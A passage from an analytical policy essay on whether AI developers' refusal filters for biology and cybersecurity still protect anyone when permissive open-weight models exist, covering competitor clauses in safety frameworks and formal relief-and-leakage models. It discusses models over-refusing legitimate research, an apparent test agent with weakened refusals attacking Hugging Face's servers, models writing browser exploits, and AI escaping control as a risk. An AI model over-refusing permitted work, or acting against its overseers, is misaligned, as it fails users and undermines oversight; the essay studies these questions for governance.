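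Small differences can also add up. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a hundredth of a noticeable harm should count as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. Similarly, a closed model that is only slightly more helpful than an open-weight one may make no visible difference to any one attacker, but it could account for several successes over thousands of attempts.

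The argument is also harder to defend when every developer relies on it. Suppose ten developers have models that could help the man, and each would answer him because the other nine would. Each is right about the others, but he gets help only because all ten reason this way. Derek Parfit proposed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. This reply is strong when all ten could refuse, but much weaker once one of them has published its weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies and the man would get help even if every closed developer refused. The reply is therefore best used before a release. A developer that publishes a dangerous model because a competitor will soon publish a similar one helps make it true for every other developer that someone else will supply the help.

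Some people would refuse the man whatever anyone else did, because they hold themselves responsible for their own conduct and not for a competitor's. Glover worried that this attitude can turn into a concern with keeping one's own hands clean, but the law sometimes supports the attitude. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the fatal cancer. Each company could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

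A developer is responsible for its own conduct, which justifies refusing a man who has revealed that he plans to hurt people, even if Kimi K3 would readily help him. That responsibility does little to justify a filter that blocks most questions about toxins, because a developer that answers an ordinary question in good faith is no more an accomplice than a shop that sells kitchen knives. To justify blocking so many legitimate questions, a broad filter has to reduce harm even though other models are available.

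### Sacks and Stoica

The argument entered American politics in July 2026, after Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers. As Forlini reported, David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and that doing so only made the country less competitive.

This is persuasive as a complaint about Hugging Face's case, because the company needed to read its own logs and a refusal protected nobody. But "without issue" could mean either that the Chinese models don't refuse or that no harm follows when they help. The July case shows only that GLM-5.2 did not refuse one piece of defensive work. Kimi K3 also did not refuse when government testers asked it to write attacks on a browser engine, and by Sacks's principle American models should write such attacks for anyone too. Letting verified defenders past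 the filter, as Anthropic's October programme does, would solve the problem he pointed to while keeping the filter for everyone else.

Taken literally, the principle also permits limits on anything that Chinese models cannot yet do, which still includes the hardest work in cybersecurity. Those limits would have to end as soon as a Chinese developer caught up. Competitiveness is a separate consideration, because American firms might lose customers even through refusals that do protect people. Someone would then have to weigh that protection against the lost business.

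Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more general case that September in an interview with Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. He doubted that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading and asked, "What's the alternative?" He argued that once such models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

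Stoica is largely right about abilities that open-weight models already have. For newer ones, a delay can still give defenders time to fix their software, so being the first to supply an ability matters even if someone else will eventually supply it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, calls the present a "defender's window". OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models to those defenders, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

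Open-weight models may also be a poorer substitute than they seem. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. A closed developer sells the model and that software as one polished product. Someone who could not assemble an equivalent from a downloaded model might still manage to use the product, although free software of this kind also exists.

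Stoica's worry about concentrated power is a good reason to want open-weight models to exist, but it does not show that closed developers should drop their hazard rules. A person can consistently think that Z.ai was right to publish GLM-5.3 and that Anthropic is right to refuse to answer some questions that GLM-5.3 will answer.

### How developers wrote the argument into policy

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that describes which abilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will apply. Many of these developers assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond some baseline. The baseline matters as much here as it does for uplift, because a model that would add a lot of risk to a world without AI may add almost none to a world where Kimi K3 is free to download.

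Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. The table describes the versions in force then.

| Developer | How competitors' models could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower them if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones |
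| OpenAI | It might lower them in the same situation, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model counts as a critical risk only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

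Outside AI, it is unusual to justify a risk by comparing it with a competitor's. Transport regulators in Europe often require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. They find the nearest parallel in biology, where a laboratory may argue that its work with a virus adds little risk because others already study it, but those laboratories work under strict public oversight.

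In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost at once. Before loosening anything, OpenAI would have to check carefully that the dangers really were different, tell the public what it was doing, judge that the change would add little to the total risk of serious harm, and stay stricter than the other developer.

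Anthropic had been more cautious in its original 2023 policy, which allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. A year later the company broadened the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But its competitor clause allowed Anthropic to lower those measures if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The company's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and to press the US government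 to act.

OpenAI's clause requires the company to stay stricter than the developer it is responding to. Anthropic's clause had no such minimum, but it committed the company to seeking a remedy that would bind everyone. Both companies relied on the premise that their own safeguards protect little when a competitor's are weak.

### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

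Anthropic unconditionally promises to maintain or improve its current protections, including filters and checks on trusted users, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On paper, the biology filter that blocked the pharmacologist's question therefore depends less on other developers than it did in 2025. The promise does not cover the cyber filter, because the policy sets no thresholds for cyberattacks.

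The stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, still depend partly on what competitors do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection that it could reduce if others did not match it, but now promises a lower level and will add to it if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more, so comparison with competitors can raise standards as well as lower them.

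Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a cautious developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the claim that refusing makes no difference, since Anthropic argues that holding back alone could make things worse.

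Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day it came out. He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that getting responsible developers to slow down unilaterally was never part of his plan for such policies. His main argument is that a company may spend a long time in a "grey zone", where it cannot show that its models are safe but also cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a company that stopped work during such a period as crying wolf.

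He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have committed the company to security measures that he thought it could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Williams and Freund add that keeping the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to prefer it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

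Karnofsky's argument is much stronger as a reason not to pause development than as a reason to drop a hazard rule. A developer that stops training new models for two years may well lose its influence, but one that refuses to help with nerve agents loses very little, and Karnofsky does not suggest that it should start helping. He is unsure whether making the filters hard to get past was worth all the effort Anthropic put into it, and the existence of Kimi K3 makes that question more pressing.

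Under the new policy, Anthropic can still appeal to marginal risk, but it must do so openly. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors, must both approve.

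### Whether any developer has used such a clause

No developer is known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, "has not yet arisen". In June it had good evidence that a substitute existed, because Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the hacking demonstration that had alarmed the US government, but it still made its cyber filter stricter. It was trying to get an export order lifted at the time, so it had reasons to look strict that had little to do with attackers.

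OpenAI has also moved towards more protection. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework containing its clause remained the foundation of its approach. In August the company slowed the training of new models to improve its monitoring and security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework to bring these measures together. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes stronger safeguards for Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. These steps are only a weak test of the clause, because no open-weight model had matched Astra.

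OpenAI has promised to announce it if it lowers its safeguards for this reason, so the lack of announcements is reassuring. It is less informative about companies whose definition of danger already takes other available models into account. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model that could help with an attack would not count as a critical risk if another available model could help equally well. Meta would then have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce, although the effect on the public might be the same as if it had lowered one.

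### Objections to measuring risk against competitors

Before a developer can safely relax a rule because of a competitor, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the rule would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether its own model had passed a danger threshold. A developer knows less about a competitor's model, and the published scores may overstate that model's capabilities. The developer may also overlook safeguards that the competitor keeps secret, such as after-the-fact monitoring.

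These difficulties are smaller with open-weight models, because anyone can download a model such as GLM-5.3 and test whether it will answer a question. That makes the first two judgements easier in the cases where people most often argue that refusing is pointless. Bias remains a problem, because a company under commercial pressure will find it convenient to conclude that a competitor is dangerous and careless.

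The effect on total risk is hard to judge even with perfect knowledge of the other model, because an attacker may not know that a more permissive model exists or may find it difficult to run. Williams and colleagues also point out that people can combine models. If one model is better at planning and another at solving practical problems, an attacker with unrestricted access to both may achieve more than with either alone. In that case, a second permissive model adds to the danger even if it is no more capable overall than the first.

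Other risks grow with the number of models or users, so an existing source of danger does not excuse a new one. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten. Similarly, a model that gives bad medical advice harms more people when more people rely on it. The no-difference argument is strongest for misuse by a fixed group of attackers, and a developer cannot assume that it holds for other dangers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was running with weakened refusals, and its owner could hardly have used the availability of other permissive models as an excuse.

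Even accurate judgements could lead to a bad result if many companies made them. Suppose that each company regards a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter. After ten such decisions, the risk would be 1.05¹⁰ times its original level, an increase of 63%. Glover's bandits, who each take only a bean, are a better comparison than Williams and colleagues' frog, which fails to notice slowly heating water, because each company adds only a small part of the total risk. Safeguards could also decline suddenly if one developer abandoned its own and the others quickly followed to avoid losing business.

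In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible. Their subject was the speed of progress rather than refusals, but the case of ten developers reasoning alike suggests the same remedy. Companies under too much competitive pressure to adopt strict rules on their own may still be willing to adopt them jointly.

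### Who sets the rule under these clauses

A clause that ties safeguards to competitors' behaviour also changes who decides how strict a hazard rule is. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests on a subject, and an equally capable model from another developer stops 40%. If OpenAI's other conditions are met, it would be allowed to relax its filters to any level above 40%. Another company with the same clause could do the same. Because each promises to stay stricter than the developer it is responding to, the two would not race each other to weaken their filters, but both could settle just above the least strict developer, which would have set a floor for all three.

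That developer might be a company in Beijing that never intended to set rules for OpenAI's customers. Neither those customers nor the people an attack might kill chose it. OpenAI would still make the final decision, so it would remain responsible. But the level of protection would depend partly on how little the least careful developer worried about misuse, and nobody authorised that developer to decide how much risk the world should accept.

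The pharmacologist in Lagos might be pleased, because a looser filter would probably let the model answer her question. Her neighbour, who has never used an AI model, would face slightly more risk and have no way to object to either company. If OpenAI kept its promise, it would tell them both about the change after deciding to make it.

Both companies say they want common rules instead. Anthropic writes in its July policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A common standard would remove the excuse that somebody else will supply the help, at least among the developers it covered. It would give their hazard rules a mandate only if the people affected, or bodies that represent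 them, helped write it. Until then, if Anthropic decides to accept more risk because others already do, it needs approval only from its own leadership, board and trustees.

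## Whether exit can support both defences at once

Anthropic could tell the pharmacologist who complains that Claude refused her venom question that she is free to ask Kimi K3, and tell her neighbour, who worries about engineered epidemics, that its filter helps to prevent them. Each reply may satisfy the person who hears it, but it is awkward to give both. If Kimi K3 is good enough for the pharmacologist, it may also be good enough for a poisoner, and then the filter prevents little. If it is useless to both, the filter may prevent a good deal, but the pharmacologist has no alternative to Claude.

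The reply to the pharmacologist is the exit defence of a hazard rule, and the reply to the neighbour is the catastrophe defence. The two defences don't strictly contradict each other, because they are about different people. A developer can rely on both if legitimate users can leave much more easily than misusers.

### Relief and leakage

Relief is the share of refused legitimate users' loss that exit restores. In a simple model,

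relief = share of refused users who switch × share of the closed model's added value they recover.

Added value means what the closed model would have given legitimate users beyond what they could do without AI. Leakage is the share of a rule's protection that is lost when would-be misusers switch, and it has the same form as relief, which covers legitimate users. Relief measures how strong the exit defence is, and one minus leakage measures how much of the catastrophe defence survives.

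If relief equals leakage, the strengths of the two defences always add up to 100%. For example, a better open-weight model that raises both relief and leakage from 30% to 70% strengthens the exit defence by 40 points and weakens the catastrophe defence by the same amount. Both defences are strong only when relief is high and leakage is low.

Relief also affects whether the rule is worth having. Let B again be the value of its full protection, and let C now be what refusals would cost legitimate users if none of them could switch. The rule does more good than harm if

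(1 − leakage) × B > (1 − relief) × C.

When relief equals leakage, this condition reduces to B > C, the same test that would apply if nobody could leave. Easy exit then makes the rule matter less to everyone but doesn't make it more or less justified.

Some invented numbers show how much the results can vary. Suppose that 90% of well-equipped security teams switch to an open-weight model when a closed model refuses their work, and that they recover 80% of the closed model's added value. Their relief is 72%. If 60% of misusers switch and recover two-thirds of the added help, leakage is 40%, and both defences are fairly strong. The results are worse for small biology laboratories that have no suitable hardware and cannot send confidential data to a host. If only 20% of them switch, again recovering 80%, their relief is 16%. If the misusers in their field are determined and all of them switch,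 again recovering two-thirds, leakage is 67%. The developer then has a very weak case that the laboratories can use alternatives, and a weak case that its refusals protect the public.

| Refused users | Relief | Leakage | Protection that survives | The rule is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped security teams | 72% | 40% | 60% | B > 0.47 × C |
| Small laboratories without hardware | 16% | 67% | 33% | B > 2.5 × C |
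| Small laboratories that can use a host | 72% | 67% | 33% | B > 0.84 × C |

Many small laboratories probably belong in the last row. A forum post, *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, describes a researcher who responded to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines by trying to design part of one on a computer, using the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide. DeepSeek helped to finish the design, which the researcher is now ready to test in the laboratory. The design may not work, but by switching models the researcher got much of the help that the other two had withheld, without needing a rack of chips. The post also asks what the safeguard "really achieved", since a misuser could have made the same switch.

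### Who finds it easier to leave

A developer might argue that legitimate users are better placed to switch, because many belong to organisations with servers and skilled staff, while most people who fantasise about an attack have neither. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly expects the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes expertise. An amateur poisoner could not easily do what Hugging Face's engineers did and switch to a self-hosted GLM-5.2.

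But the poisoner doesn't have to run a model if a hosting service will answer. Misusers also avoid several obstacles that legitimate users face, since they don't need an employer's approval and can ignore a ban on Chinese models. Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem" in July, after usage policies held up its staff but not an attacker. The case shows that a rule can hold up only the people who obey it, but it doesn't show misusers switching to open-weight models, because the attacker was OpenAI's own test agent.

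Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this asymmetry into a formal model. The model concerns a laboratory that withholds a dangerous AI system, but the logic carries over to refusals. Sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each wait a random time before they find an adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the share that has one after t years is

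1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, 61% of the adversaries would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'. The rates are assumptions, and Commey stresses that the result does not make open release the better policy. One reason is that another group, opportunists, hardly look for substitutes. Their λ is close to zero, so a restriction keeps nearly all its effect on them.

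A developer can therefore defend both claims when the likely misusers are opportunists, such as a teenager who would try to break into a school's network if Claude made it easy. It cannot defend both when the danger comes from patient, well-funded groups, which are largely what the catastrophe defence is about.

### Different defences for biology and security

A developer could also use each defence in a different field. In computer security it could point to alternatives, since Hugging Face found one in July. In biology, where a single success might kill millions, it could rely on the protection its filter gives. This is consistent because the filters are separate and developers already judge the two fields separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a model as highly capable in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background. The equivalent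 test in cybersecurity is whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

This works only if leakage in biology is low, and the evidence is discouraging. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology or offensive security tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its security test. Apparently, people who want to misuse a model for biology can find a capable one that seldom refuses about as easily as those who want one for cyberattacks.

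The division by field also does nothing for people whom the biology filter refuses, such as a virologist, who gains nothing from a security engineer's access to other models. Security is itself too broad for one defence. Open-weight models can explain a suspicious file but are still behind closed models on the hardest attacks, so the exit defence suits the first kind of work and the catastrophe defence suits the second. A developer would do better to make its case task by task.

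### Rules that last only as long as the lag

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a reason to treat hazard rules as temporary. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular level of ability falls quickly. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, a government would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of uranium.

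Toner therefore recommends using the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The preparations need not involve AI, and Toner's examples include crisis plans for large cyberattacks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains. On this view, a hazard rule can be useful even if it only works until an open-weight model catches up.

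The two defences hold at different stages of the lag. Suppose that 90% of legitimate users and 60% of misusers would switch to an open-weight model. While that model recovers only a tenth of the closed model's added value for either group, relief is 9% and leakage is 6%. The rule protects people well, but refused users have almost no alternative, so the developer still has to justify the rule to them. Once the open-weight model catches up fully, relief is 90% and leakage is 60%. The developer can then tell refused users to go elsewhere, but most of the protection has gone.

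The buffer may also be too short. Toner warns that the defences could be very hard to build, or that a new technique could suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious actors may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would weaken a closed developer's rule before any open-weight model matched the ability the rule restricts.

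Commey gives a precise test of whether a head start is useful: defenders must have their protection in place before adversaries get an equivalent ability privately and before it becomes public. Let defenders finish at rate μ, let adversaries succeed by theft or another private route at rate λ, and let the public version arrive after τ years. If both waits are random with constant rates, the chance that defenders finish first is

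μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose that defenders need six months on average, adversaries need a year, and an open-weight model catches up after six months. Defenders finish first 52% of the time. Doubling the lag to a year would raise that to 63%, while keeping the lag at six months and doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to 73%. A developer that justifies its rule by the lag therefore has a strong reason to help defenders work faster.

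### Relief without leaving

Trusted access is another form of relief, because an approved user can get her answer from the closed model without switching. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that the effect can be large. Daybreak, the company's programme for security professionals, has two tiers. The Blue tier removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% with no special access.

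For this kind of work, a Blue user gains almost nothing, because the model itself still refuses without the filters. Blue is for more ordinary defence, including malware analysis and incident response, which the test did not measure. A Red user gets nearly everything without using an open-weight model, but must accept identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

In the small-laboratory example, trusted access could make up for most of what exit fails to restore. If developers approved 60% of the laboratories and gave them everything they asked for, and the rest switched at the old rate, relief would be

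0.60 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 66%.

The rule would then be worthwhile if B were only about as large as C, instead of two and a half times as large. But trusted access wouldn't reduce leakage, which would still be 67%, or slightly more if a few misusers passed the checks.

Special access also leaves out many of the people who most need relief. OpenAI offers special access for the life sciences to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic who had subscribed for about three years complained that the filters still obstructed ordinary work in genomics and teaching, and saw further problems with the advice to apply for trusted access.

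*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modelled on the checks banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists and be responsible for vetting them, while the developer would screen the biological sequences its models produced and monitor for suspicious patterns of use. A university biologist might get access much faster. An independent researcher would have nobody to vouch for her, and developers might not accept assurances from a small institute in Lagos.

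Money is an easier problem to solve. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised access, starting in the United States, for organisations with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. Many of them could never host a large model themselves, so the subsidy may help them more than any open-weight release would.

Even generous trusted access would not support the exit defence, because an approved user depends on the developer as much as before, and the developer can withdraw its approval. Trusted access instead supports the claim that the rule barely burdens legitimate users because the developer lets them through. That claim is compatible with the catastrophe defence, which makes trusted access the most promising of these options. But the developer still decides whom to trust, and the people it turns away have not given it that power.

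### What a developer would have to show

A developer that wants to use both defences should apply them to the same requests at the same time. If it cites Kimi K3 as an alternative for the pharmacologist, it must also count it as an alternative for the poisoner. Otherwise it can make its case look stronger than it is by pairing the best-equipped users with the least persistent misusers. A comparison of 72% relief with 40% leakage might do this.

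Commey suggests measures for reviewing a model's release, and most of them also apply to a hazard rule. Reviewers would estimate how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute when access is restricted. They would also measure how much a safeguard deters misuse separately from how much it hinders legitimate work. A developer can study the effect on legitimate work fairly directly by following up with users after a refusal to ask whether they found help elsewhere, how good it was and how the delay affected them.

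Leakage is harder, because nobody can survey would-be poisoners. A developer could still put a ceiling on it by assuming that every misuser switches and measuring how much help the alternatives give. A trial might assign novices at random to work on harmless stand-in tasks with no AI, with the best open-weight model or with the closed model. If 5%, 15% and 20% of them succeeded, leakage would be at most

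(15 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 67%,

leaving aside any attackers whom the closed developer's monitoring would have caught. Such a trial would need far more people than the 153 who took part in the Massachusetts study, and it would be out of date within months. It would still be better evidence than a developer's assurance that its rule makes a difference.

The developer also has to show that its filter stops hazardous requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the models in its BioSecBench-Refusal tests missed many of the concealed hazards. Someone whose request gets through has no need to switch models, so even zero leakage would not mean that the rule worked.

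### When a rule should lapse

Some costs of a hazard rule don't shrink when users leave. The developer has to maintain the filter and handle complaints, and people lose time before they switch. If F stands for these fixed costs, the rule should lapse when

(1 − leakage) × B < (1 − relief) × C + F.

Suppose B is 150, C is 100 and F is 10, and that relief and leakage are equal. The rule is worth keeping until both reach 80%. After that it still prevents some harm, but not enough to justify keeping it. Nobody can put reliable numbers on B and C, so a developer would need conditions it can check, such as whether a freely available model now gives novices about the same help with a particular task.

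Current policies are poorly suited to detecting when a rule has stopped protecting anyone. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. These fixed baselines are sensible for deciding whether AI has made the world more dangerous. They cannot show whether a rule still protects anyone, because a model that has crossed the threshold stays across it however many open-weight models match it.

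OpenAI's clause on competitors takes account of what else is available, but it lets the company loosen a rule and never end it, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer. That minimum means little when the competitor is an open-weight model whose users can remove its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version of the framework in August, which it could use to add expiry conditions.

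One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) requires protecting a model against theft only if no open-weight model on the market is more capable, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Hazard rules need a narrower comparison, because an open-weight model might be better overall but worse at the task the rule covers, or too awkward for an opportunist to use.

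Each restriction could sensibly expire after six months unless the developer renewed it with fresh evidence. Anthropic could do this in the risk reports it already publishes every three to six months, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. An outside body should check the evidence, because commercial pressure may tempt a developer to drop a useful rule early. The developer may also keep a useless rule for years, since an attack that followed a relaxed rule would get more publicity than the loss of a medicine that was never made.

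Automatic expiry is riskier in biology than in security. A closed developer can restore a filter the next day, but it cannot take back an answer it has already given, and one answer might be enough to cause serious harm. For the most dangerous biological requests, it would be reasonable to keep the rule until evidence showed that it no longer helped, instead of dropping it for lack of evidence that it still did.

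A review of the pharmacologist's venom question would start by testing whether the best open-weight models answer it and similar questions about as well as Fable 5.2 does. If they do, Anthropic should let such questions through unless it can show that the filter still stops people who would not switch to an open-weight model. A restriction on writing complete attacks on web browsers was easier to justify in July, when Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models at writing them. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox in October would have been a good reason to bring the next review forward.
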